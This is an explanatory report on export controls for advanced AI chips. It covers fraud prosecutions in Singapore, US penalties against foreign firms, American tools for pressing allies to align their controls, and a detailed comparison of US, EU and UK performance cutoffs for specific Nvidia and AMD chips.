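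Yong's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned* reports that the case began with an anonymous tip and that Singapore's home affairs minister said the authorities had investigated it independently. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports charges against a fourth person in April 2026 over servers from Dell.

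More charges followed on 1 July 2026, this time against four companies as well. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* describes alleged lies to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. Police barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

In November the police announced money-laundering charges against a fifth person and two more companies, as 聯合新聞網's *新加坡查AI伺服器詐欺案 起訴1男2公司涉洗錢* reports. The charges concern 917 servers that the two companies bought in 41 transactions for more than US$100 million. The next court date is 4 January 2027, and each charge carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. No court has yet convicted anyone in the case.

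The authorities do not claim that every server contained Nvidia chips. The servers cost about $110,000 each on average, and a server with eight leading Nvidia chips usually costs more than twice that, which suggests that many did not contain eight of those chips. The servers went on to Malaysia, and the minister said it was unclear whether that was their final destination. Reuters corrected its June 2025 report to remove a reference to chips being transferred to China.

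A prosecutor in Singapore does not have to settle these questions, since the alleged crime was lying to the suppliers. That makes the case easier to bring without an export law but limits it to sales in which someone deceived the supplier. A supplier that knew where its servers were going and sold them anyway would not have been defrauded. Prosecutors in Keelung are alleging something closer to that situation, against people who worked for the sellers.

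Singapore also matters because companies receive invoices there for chips shipped elsewhere. It accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, but chips shipped there accounted for less than 2 per cent. An export cutoff there would do little about servers that never pass through the country, but Singapore's fraud law applies to false statements made there, wherever the goods are.

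### Is US jurisdiction enough?

One can argue from the same evidence that allied copies of the US cutoffs are mainly symbolic. The FDPR already covers nearly all the chips. In November 2026 TSMC suspended Chinese designers' orders within days of a change in American law, without Taiwan having to pass a law of its own. BIS has also shown that it can punish conduct abroad.

The largest recent example concerns Applied Materials, which sent partly built chipmaking machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, finished them there and shipped them to SMIC, a Chinese foundry on the Entity List. It apparently believed that the work in South Korea had turned the machines into non-American goods. BIS rejected this and imposed a $252.5 million penalty in February 2026, as Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports. The penalty was about twice the value of the machines, so it was close to the legal maximum,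 and BIS did not need a matching South Korean rule to impose it.

German companies have also paid. Exyte, an engineering firm, agreed to a $1.5 million penalty because its Shanghai affiliate had arranged transfers of equipment to SMIC inside China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* (2026). It had to pay within 75 days to keep its access to American exports. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over sales to Huawei and avoided prosecution by cooperating.

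These examples involve established companies that want to keep trading with the United States, and one of them, Exyte, reported itself. A trading company set up to make a few purchases has no such relationship to protect, and BIS can blacklist it only after learning its name. American penalties can also be slow. Applied Materials settled more than three and a half years after its last illegal shipment, in July 2022, and SMIC had long had the machines by then. A customs officer enforcing a permit requirement can at least stop a shipment before it leaves.

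The United States can prosecute people who are in the country. In March 2026, for example, prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. If suspects stay in Taiwan or Singapore, the US government has to persuade another government to act.

Allied rules probably add little for TSMC and the big server makers, which already follow US law for commercial reasons, and more for small intermediaries. Even for intermediaries, a cutoff in an ally's law is only part of what is needed. Singapore has brought a serious case without one, and a Taiwanese cutoff would accomplish little if customs officers rarely checked shipments or accepted false declarations. For the same reason, under its November rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security considers more than a country's laws when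 it reviews licences for the five newly restricted countries. It also considers how well each country's controls work and how closely its officials cooperate on enforcement, and it says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion.

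## What tools does Washington use to bring allies into line?

The United States can ease an ally's access to American technology or threaten to restrict it. BIS has sometimes combined the two by claiming the power to license a foreign company's goods, then giving up that power when the company's government adopts controls that BIS accepts. It has made this offer for chipmaking machines but not for AI chips, for which it has relied on country groups, trade agreements and licence requirements.

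### The Dutch and Japanese precedent

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. The rule hurt the American manufacturers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA more than their foreign competitors, chiefly ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Washington therefore asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict the same kinds of machine. Since 2019 the Dutch government had withheld a licence for ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The new request mainly concerned the previous generation, immersion machines.

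The three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but did not publish it. Each ally then wrote its own rule:

- Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list, with effect from 23 July 2023.
- The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, and for some other equipment, on 1 September 2023.

Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch government named China as the target. Japan's rule took effect nine and a half months after the American one, and the Dutch rule almost eleven months after it.

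The Dutch and American rules did not match completely, and one difference was the cutoff for immersion machines. The Dutch rule covered machines that can align the layers of a chip to within 1.5 nanometres. In October 2023 BIS set the American cutoff at 2.4 nanometres in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). This wider limit also covered two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. BIS claimed jurisdiction over these machines if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory, unless the exporting country had them on its own control list. The Dutch government put both models on its list in September 2024, and ASML has since applied for those licences to The Hague instead of Washington.

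BIS also adjusted its rules to match its allies'. According to the 2023 law-firm commentary on Mondaq, BIS was apparently trying to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions when it added equipment to its controls that October.

The allied rules also left a gap in servicing. BIS restricted the support Americans could give advanced Chinese factories as well as the machines they could sell them, while the Dutch and Japanese rules mainly covered listed equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. ASML was working through older orders and many of the machines were below the cutoffs, so the rise doesn't show that the Dutch rule failed. But by December 2024 BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made equipment.

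### Exemptions for equivalent controls

BIS responded with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* of December 2024, which extended the FDPR to certain foreign-made machines going to China. The rule covered a machine if it contained a chip from a factory that used American tools. BIS told exporters to treat the presence of any chip as a warning sign that the rule applied. Practically every modern machine contains a chip, so BIS was claiming authority over much of what its allies' toolmakers sold to China.

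BIS then exempted companies exporting from 33 countries, unless their headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 25 of the EU's 27 members, Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS explained that the exempted countries' governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the legal authority to control the equipment.

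Companies in other countries can avoid the American licence requirement for the most sensitive machines if their government has "equivalent" controls. BIS sets two conditions for this:

1. The machine is on the country's export control list.
2. The country applies the same licence review policy as the United States.

The second condition is harder to meet. A government that listed a machine but approved sales that BIS would refuse would not qualify. The 33 listed countries do not have to meet this condition, so a government BIS already trusts can keep its exemption with looser licensing than an unlisted country would need.

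In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put new controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and the technology for the newest type of transistor. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that exporters needed licences even for Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which BIS normally exempts from controls of this type. But BIS also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for exports to countries with comparable controls of their own. BIS said in its press release that it expected more countries to adopt similar controls soon.

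BIS decides eligibility for IEC item by item and publishes the results in a table on its website. The early list was close Western European allies plus Australia and Japan, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*. On 17 September, 11 days after the rule came out, BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan for particular items (*Updated License Exception*, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) describes the eligible countries as a small group with harmonised controls.

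It is hard to tell how much the exception achieved, because some allies had acted before BIS offered it. BIS presented the September controls as consistent with those its partners had already put in place. The exception rewarded these allies and gave others a reason to follow.

BIS has made no comparable offer for AI chips. The version of the FDPR that covers them has no exemption for countries with equivalent controls, so a Taiwanese exporter that needed a Taiwanese permit to send an H100 to China would still need the American licence. ASML benefited from the Dutch rule because it could deal with its own government, whereas a Taiwanese chip cutoff would mean TSMC had to apply to two governments.

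### Country groups and the top tier

A favourable country group can cancel the effect of an unfavourable one. Israel, for example, is in D:4, whose members normally need licences for AI chips. It is also in A:6, a group of moderately trusted countries, so BIS doesn't require a licence based on destination. Membership in A:6 does not, however, make Israeli chip designers eligible to become authorized under the foundry rule.

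Taiwan and Singapore are also in A:6, but BIS added Singapore to the list of restricted destinations in November 2026. Membership therefore does not guarantee that Taiwan will avoid the same treatment. BIS can also move a country to a less favourable group.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered a larger reward. It placed Taiwan and 17 other destinations in a top tier with almost unrestricted access to American AI chips. Taiwan's economy ministry said this should "give confidence" in its controls and in its companies' respect for the law, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail. But Taiwan received this access without adopting a chip cutoff, so the top tier gave it little reason to adopt one.

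The offer to middle-tier countries was better designed for that purpose. A government could double its national allowance to the equivalent of about 100,000 advanced chips by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls with American ones. BIS dropped the rule before any government could use the offer, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

### Tariffs and trade agreements

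In trade talks, American negotiators can ask for export controls while bargaining over tariffs. In January 2026 the United States agreed to lower tariffs on chips for Taiwanese companies that expand production in America, and Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the country. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States and warned of tariffs of up to 100 per cent otherwise. The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), which includes export-control commitments, followed in February.

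The tariff threat was aimed mainly at investment, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to Taiwan's promise on export controls. Negotiators can also trade one demand against the other. If Taiwan's government made concessions on factories, it might expect Washington to be more patient about Taiwan matching US cutoffs.

Malaysia has an agreement of the same name. Its Article 5.2 covers alignment with US export controls, and Article 5.1 covers cases where Washington restricts imports from a third country. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that an opposition member asked in parliament whether Malaysia would have to impose sanctions on China, its largest trading partner, whenever the United States did. The trade ministry had previously said that the two governments would discuss any action under Article 5.1 and that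 Malaysia would have to act only on matters of shared concern. If Malaysia reads Article 5.2 the same way, it will decide case by case whether to align with US export controls.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has punished allied companies before. In the 1980s it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Japan tightened its export law in 1987, raising the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, while Congress was still debating sanctions. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years anyway. The threat of sanctions had helped change an ally's law, but Japan was enforcing rules it had already agreed to, and Washington had proof of a serious breach.

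The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the spring of 2026, would press allies that have not agreed to a rule by giving them a deadline to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the United States would extend its jurisdiction over their companies' machines. The bill does not appear to have become law by the end of November. Because it covers chipmaking equipment, it would not by itself require Taiwan to adopt a cutoff for AI chips.

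The bill would give the Dutch government an ultimatum in place of a negotiation. Supporters can point out that in September 2024 the Netherlands listed machines over which BIS had already claimed jurisdiction. But the Dutch and Japanese made their first and larger changes after private talks, in which neither had to be seen giving way to a deadline. A public deadline would make it harder for them to agree without appearing to give way.

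The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 according to Gibson Dunn, places no duty on allies.

### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS used the licence requirement of November 2026 to put pressure on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it did not need a new act of Congress. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, and the rule sets no test that a country must fail first.

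The Bureau of Industry and Security said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, add licence requirements for chips or downgrade those countries' status under US export controls. It could also put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

The new requirement has a stricter standard of review than the one for some countries that BIS has long treated as risky. A&O Shearman notes a presumption of approval for sales to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, while BIS reviews applications for the five case by case. An application to send H100s to a Vietnamese company therefore starts from a better position than one for a Singaporean company, provided no restricted Chinese party is involved. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that BIS also weighs each country's own controls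 and cooperation. This gives governments a reason to improve both, but BIS has not said what a country must do to get off the list.

BIS exempts American-owned data centres, provided the exporter files monthly reports, so the large American cloud companies can keep building in Malaysia and the requirement falls mainly on local and other foreign operators. The exemption protects American business and reduces the harm to Malaysia, but it also reduces the pressure on the Malaysian government.

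### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia had introduced its own permit 16 months earlier. Since 14 July 2025, it has required a trade permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Traders must give at least 30 days' notice before moving goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). The trade ministry said the permit rule would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

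The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* went too far in concluding that Malaysia had effectively become an extension of US export controls. The ministry identified the chips by their origin and described them as high-performance but announced no TPP cutoff, so customs officers have no number to check. The permit also applies only when chips leave the country. Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Industry sources told the newspaper that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market.

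The weakness of the arrangement became clear after the November rule. Malaysia had by then required export permits for more than a year without knowing which companies had chips to export. On 1 December Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the buyers so that customs could record the equipment and see whether anyone later shipped it out.

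Malaysia's government did not contest the American rule. Johari said it would tell all 117 approved data-centre projects to comply once Washington sent the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He also wanted American officials to tell Malaysia which companies planned to bring in chips. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg "We will comply" in an interview carried by The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia also promised to tell data-centre operators not to serve companies that the United States had newly blacklisted.

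Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures could reveal diversion better than the export permit does. If a company has declared 5,000 processors but its building draws enough power for only 500, officials have a reason to inspect it. The disclosures would not identify the customers who rent the chips.

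Singapore offered to help with inspections but did not offer a matching rule. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government could help the United States check companies there. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, he also said that Singapore tracks the chips in its data centres and knows "exactly how they are deployed". The same day, officials from the two countries agreed to work on arrangements to maintain trusted access for users in Singapore.

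American officials had already taken part in such an inspection in June 2025, at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company accused of diverting chips. But the Singaporean authorities said in November 2026 that their American counterparts had given them "limited information or assistance" in their investigation of companies including Megaspeed. Both governments have therefore asked Washington for more information, which it could provide without either of them changing its laws.

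### The United Arab Emirates

In October 2023, BIS extended its AI chip controls to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other countries to stop diversion, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The UAE then negotiated its access directly with Washington. In May 2025 the two governments announced plans for a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to bring its national-security rules closer to America's and guard against diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42.

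A separate rule in July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, formalised the country's special status. Exporters still need a licence unless every party to the sale has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight, but BIS presumes it will approve applications. The November rule lists the UAE separately from groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which suggests that BIS had moved the country out of them.

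This arrangement depends on who receives the chips and leaves BIS to define which chips are controlled. It gives Washington direct control over the buyers it has approved, and it can work without the UAE setting its own cutoff. It also makes the UAE's access depend on American decisions about particular companies, which a later administration could reverse.

### What the tools produced

| Tool | Main case | Result so far | Type of alignment |
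|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement, with US jurisdiction in reserve | Netherlands and Japan | National controls within 11 months; Dutch list extended in 2024 | Formal, with gaps |
| IEC licence exception | Western Europe, Australia, Japan | National controls on quantum and chip technology, some of them adopted earlier | Formal, item by item |
| Top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule | Taiwan | No new cutoff; BIS never enforced the rule | None |
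| Trade agreement | Taiwan and Malaysia | Written commitments on export controls | Promised |
| Licence requirement for the destination | Malaysia and Singapore | Disclosure plans, inspections and talks | Informal cooperation |
| Approval of named buyers | UAE | Access for approved parties and a promise to align rules | Partial |

The formal results came from governments that already had strong licensing systems and, in the Dutch and Japanese cases, companies that made the controlled goods. These governments controlled the supply, so a matching list could stop a sale at its source. Malaysia, as Johari pointed out, makes none of the AI chips it imports. Washington mostly needs to know who is using the chips there and whether they stay in the country, and Malaysia could adopt the American cutoff and still not know either. Taiwan is closer to the Dutch position because it makes the chips, but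 it has not had the same incentive.

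## Which cutoffs have the EU and other allies adopted?

The EU and the UK have written cutoffs for AI chips into their own law. Both started at a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000, compared with 4,800 in the United States. In November 2026 the EU added a lower band for dense data-centre chips. Neither the EU nor the UK could take its cutoff from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of 42 countries whose common list supplies most European controls on dual-use goods.

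### Why Wassenaar has no AI chip cutoff

Wassenaar members add to their list only by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin, says Russia has consistently vetoed additions since 2022. The members negotiate in private, and the European Commission's January 2024 white paper was more careful, referring only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

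Members can still agree to loosen old controls. According to The National Law Review, the changes that reached the EU from the international regimes in 2026 included higher cutoffs for many industrial lasers (2 kilowatts instead of 1) and for rechargeable battery cells (500 watt-hours per kilogram instead of 350). The tightening it reports came from the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items and does not include Russia. The group lowered its cutoff for DNA-building machines from 1,500 bases per chain to 500.

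The common list contains an old entry for "neural network integrated circuits" with no numerical cutoff. Governments probably did not read it as covering today's AI chips, since they created a new entry. The EU kept the old entry and added a note referring readers to the new cutoff.

### Commitments outside the consensus

Like-minded governments have worked around Russia's veto by agreeing among themselves what to control. Each government commits to these controls and adds them to its own list.

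EU law made this method difficult, because the Commission may amend the common EU list only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under the international regimes or through treaties, and Wassenaar had agreed nothing on AI chips. In its white paper, the Commission proposed to act once the member states had confirmed commitments of their own, which they did on 23 May 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that they had "all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments" to control additional items.

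The reference to Wassenaar is probably there to meet the legal condition. The states made the promise as members of the group, although the group had decided nothing. The word "also" may be there to cover Cyprus, the one EU country outside Wassenaar. A company that lost a sale could argue that this stretches the condition, since a commitment under a regime normally follows a decision by the regime. The Commission could answer that members are free to promise more than the group requires. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have twice let the Commission use this method.

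*EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (WorldECR, 2025), citing a European Parliament briefing, describes the method as a way to get around Russia's veto. The member states endorsed the new items even though the regimes could not agree on them unanimously (University of Liège, 2025). But the Commission relied on all 27 states having accepted the commitments, so a single government might still be able to hold up an addition.

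EU law also lets each member state keep its own national control list, and in July 2026 the EU published a compilation of lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland's list covers high-performance chips, such as graphics processors and tensor processors, and computers that contain them (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The advantage of a common EU entry is that an exporter cannot avoid it by shipping from a different member state.

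### How the Commission changes the list

The Commission amends the list through a delegated act, a measure it can adopt without a new law passing through the whole legislative process:

1. The Commission consults experts from every member state and adopts the act.
2. The Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend the period by another two.
3. If neither objects, the Commission publishes the act in the EU's Official Journal, and it takes effect the next day.

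| Step | AI chips of 6,000 TPP or more | Lower band for data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Member states confirm their commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Commission adopts or announces the act | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Publication | 14 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| Entry into force | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |

The process took about six months the first time and seven the second. Exporters formally had one day's notice, but *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the customs-software company AEB, notes that the Commission had released a draft of the 2026 changes in September. Buyers can use the two months after the draft's release to stock up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused a long delay in its own rules because of this risk. The risk is smaller in Europe because the American licence requirement already applies to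 most of the same chips.

The Commission's power to do this runs for five years at a time, starting on 9 September 2021. The Commission had used it seven times by December 2025, once to remove Russia from the EU's general export authorisations after the invasion of Ukraine. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published in July, the Commission argued for extending the power for another five years without a new vote. The first period ended days before the Commission announced the 2026 changes, so those changes appear to depend on the extension.

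### The 2025 entry: 6,000 TPP

The EU's AI chip entry is 3A501.a.16. The "3" stands for electronics and the "A" for equipment and components. The next digit shows where a control comes from: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the missile regime, 2 for the nuclear suppliers' group and, since November 2025, 5 for items that only the EU's own commitments cover. People in the trade call the entries with a 5 the "500 series". Wassenaar's list of general-purpose chips stops at item 14 and the EU's additions begin at 15, so they could be added to the end of the common list if Wassenaar's members ever agreed on them.

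Entry 3A501.a.16 covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a TPP of 6,000 or more. Entry 4A507 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain such chips. The European Commission defines TPP in almost the same words as BIS, so EU and US exporters should get the same TPP from the same datasheet.

The EU text contains an error in a worked example. The Commission explains that a chip can reach the cutoff of 6,000 with 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is right, because 750 × 8 = 6,000, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800, the American cutoff. The 16-bit figure should be 375 trillion. BIS uses 300 trillion in its own example, so whoever adapted the American note evidently forgot to change it. The formula itself is correct, and exporters should follow it, but someone who relied on the example could treat a chip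 with a TPP of 4,800 as controlled.

The 2025 entry has no density test and no exception for consumer products, so it covers Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in January 2025, just as it covers a data-centre chip. The card does about 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 6,700.

### The 2026 band: dense chips below 6,000

The 2025 entry left open the gap that BIS had closed with its density test in 2023. For example, splitting an H100 design into three chips would give each a TPP of about 5,280, below the EU's cutoff of 6,000.

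Since 20 November 2026 the EU has controlled chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. If an H100 were split into three equal chips, each would keep the original's density of 19.4 and so be controlled. The 1,600 and 5.92 thresholds match those in the American paragraph 3A090.a.2, and the EU measures chip area in the same way.

The band applies only to chips designed for data centres, which the EU defines broadly as facilities that house and connect equipment for storing, processing or transmitting data. BIS considers whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres, but the National Law Review's account of the EU note mentions only design. If the EU considers only design, a European exporter could argue that a gaming chip sold to cloud companies falls outside the band, whereas American rules would also take its marketing into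 account.

The Commission extended the controls on computers and assemblies to match, and they now cover analogue computers that contain the listed chips. It also listed the masks that foundries use to print these chips, so sending masks to a foundry outside the EU can require a licence before any chips are made.

### Where an EU exporter needs a licence

BIS sets its licence requirements by country group, whereas an item on the EU's list needs authorisation for every destination outside the EU, although EU001, a standing authorisation, covers exports to nine close partners. The EU controls fewer kinds of chip than the United States but requires a licence for more destinations. For example, a German company needs a licence from the German authorities to send an H200 to a university in Seoul, because EU001 does not cover South Korea. BIS does not require a licence solely because the destination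 is South Korea.

Listed goods can generally move freely within the EU, except for a short list of particularly sensitive items, which need authorisation even between member states.

EU sanctions prohibit selling Russia anything on the dual-use list, with some exceptions, instead of just requiring a licence, so each new entry automatically widens the ban. Russia's veto in Wassenaar could not prevent the EU from cutting off Russia's access to these goods.

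The list determines which exports need permission, but it has no review standards like the American ones, such as a presumption of denial for China. Officials in each member state decide applications, so two countries with the same cutoff can reach opposite decisions about the same sale.

EU law also has a shorter reach than American law. EU controls cover goods that leave the EU or pass through it, and deliveries between other countries arranged by a broker based in the EU. If a Taiwanese factory ships an H200 directly to Malaysia for a European customer, with no European broker involved, the EU cutoff does not apply. Europe makes few of the chips concerned, so the entry probably matters most for servers that European companies import and later resell.

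### The United Kingdom

The UK had a TPP cutoff of 6,000 a year and a half before the EU. The UK Government's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) took effect on 1 April 2024 and prohibited unlicensed exports to any destination under an entry called PL9013.a.4. A chip had to meet two conditions:

- a TPP of 6,000 or more;
- a transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting memory.

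BIS used this design in 2022 and dropped it in October 2023, about five months before the UK adopted it. The British control therefore did not cover Nvidia's H800, which had slowed links.

The UK also calculated TPP differently from BIS and the EU, which count only the bit length of the inputs. The UK used the longest bit length of any input or output. Read literally, the British wording could quadruple the TPP of a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps its running total at 32 bits. If the chip did 200 trillion operations per second, its TPP would be 1,600 in the United States and, on that reading, 6,400 in the UK. The British example multiplies 16-bit operations by 16, which does not settle whether the literal reading is correct.

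The UK entry was wider in one respect. It included analogue processors, some of them light-based, and counted each of their operations at 8 bits. The American and EU entries apply only to chips with digital processing units.

The UK government amended the entry's technical parameters in May 2025. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025), an earlier notice from the government's licensing office, had said the change was aimed at chips "most suitable for AI training". Chamber International's *Notice to exporters 2025/13* (2025), which reprints the later government notice, calls the amendments "administrative". On 16 December 2025 the UK deleted the entry and adopted the EU's numbering, including 3A501a16, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025).

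The UK government switched mainly because of Northern Ireland, where the EU's dual-use rules apply directly under the UK's agreement with the EU. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* quotes the government's aim to "avoid regulatory divergence between Great Britain and Northern Ireland". Rules in the two places had differed from 15 November to 16 December 2025.

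The EU's 2026 changes have probably reopened that gap. If they took effect in Northern Ireland as the 2025 changes did, a company in Belfast has needed a licence to export an A100 since 20 November 2026, while a company in Liverpool won't need one until the UK adds the new band. The government's *Notices to exporters* include proposed amendments to the UK's controls from autumn 2026, so a change may follow soon.

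The UK also has general licences, which let exporters ship certain goods to certain countries without applying each time. In June 2026 it merged two of them and added South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Uruguay as destinations, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK’s new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026). Five months later BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore. The two decisions show the governments treating Singapore differently, though they may not conflict over chips, because a general licence can exclude particular goods.

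### Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia

All four countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose common control list has no TPP cutoff. Any of them that wants one has to put it in national law, as the UK did. Japan has already used its own list to control chipmaking equipment beyond what the common list covers.

A TPP cutoff in South Korea would not cover the country's most important contribution to AI hardware, high-bandwidth memory. South Korean companies make most of the world's supply. Ordinary memory does no arithmetic, so it has no TPP, and BIS covers high-bandwidth memory with a separate limit on bandwidth.

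A trader in Tokyo needs an American licence under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to send an H200 to Shanghai, whatever these countries' own lists contain. The table below leaves out the four countries, but they may have cutoffs of their own.

### The rules side by side

| Entry | Chips covered | Limited to data-centre chips? | Destinations | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Only below 4,800 | Depends on country group, buyer and use | 4,800 cutoff since 2022, density test since 2023 |
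| US 3A090.b | TPP of 2,400 to below 4,800 with density of 1.6 to below 5.92; or 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to below 5.92 | Yes, below 4,800 | Depends on country group, buyer and use | Since 2023 |
| EU 3A501.a.16 | TPP of 6,000 or more | No | All outside the EU; EU001 covers nine partners | Since 15 November 2025 |
| EU lower band | TPP of 1,600 to below 6,000 with density of 5.92 or more | Yes | All outside the EU; EU001 covers nine partners | Since 20 November 2026 |
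| UK PL9013.a.4 (original text) | TPP of 6,000 or more and links of 600 GB/s or more | No | All | From 1 April 2024; amended in May 2025, deleted in December 2025 |
| UK 3A501a16 | TPP of 6,000 or more, following the EU | No | All, subject to general licences | Since 16 December 2025 |

The EU has no equivalent of 3A090.b, the American paragraph for less dense chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 on a die of 814 square millimetres has a density of 3.7. BIS controls it under 3A090.b, but its TPP is below the EU's 6,000 cutoff and its density is too low for the EU's lower band.

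### Six chips on both lists

The next table applies the American and EU cutoffs to four chips compared earlier and to two others, the RTX 5090 and the AMD MI250, a 2021 data-centre chip. The figures for the last two are approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Density | US list | EU list from November 2025 | EU list from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a | Covered | Covered |
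| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,700 | 9 | 3A090.a; exceptions possible | Covered | Covered |
| AMD MI250 | 5,800 | 4 | 3A090.a | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a; exceptions possible | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a | Not covered | Covered |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090.a and .b | Not covered | Not covered |

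The lists agree on the H200, which is far above every cutoff, and on the H20, which is below all of them. In 2025, however, the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 by letter, separately from its published cutoffs, and the EU list has no equivalent.

The A100 was outside the EU's control for a year and now barely falls under the lower band. Its die is 826 square millimetres, so it reaches the density cutoff of 5.92 at a TPP of about 4,890, and its actual TPP is 4,992. If Nvidia disabled a little over 2 per cent of the chip's arithmetic units, its TPP would fall to about 4,880 and its density to 5.91. BIS would still control the chip because its TPP would be above 4,800, but the EU would not.

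AMD's MI250 has a fairly high TPP but a low density because it spreads its computing power over two large dies, with a total area of roughly 1,450 square millimetres. It is above the American cutoff of 4,800, which applies regardless of density, but meets neither EU test. Its sister chip, the MI250X, has about 6 per cent more computing power, with a TPP of about 6,130, and is on both the American and EU lists.

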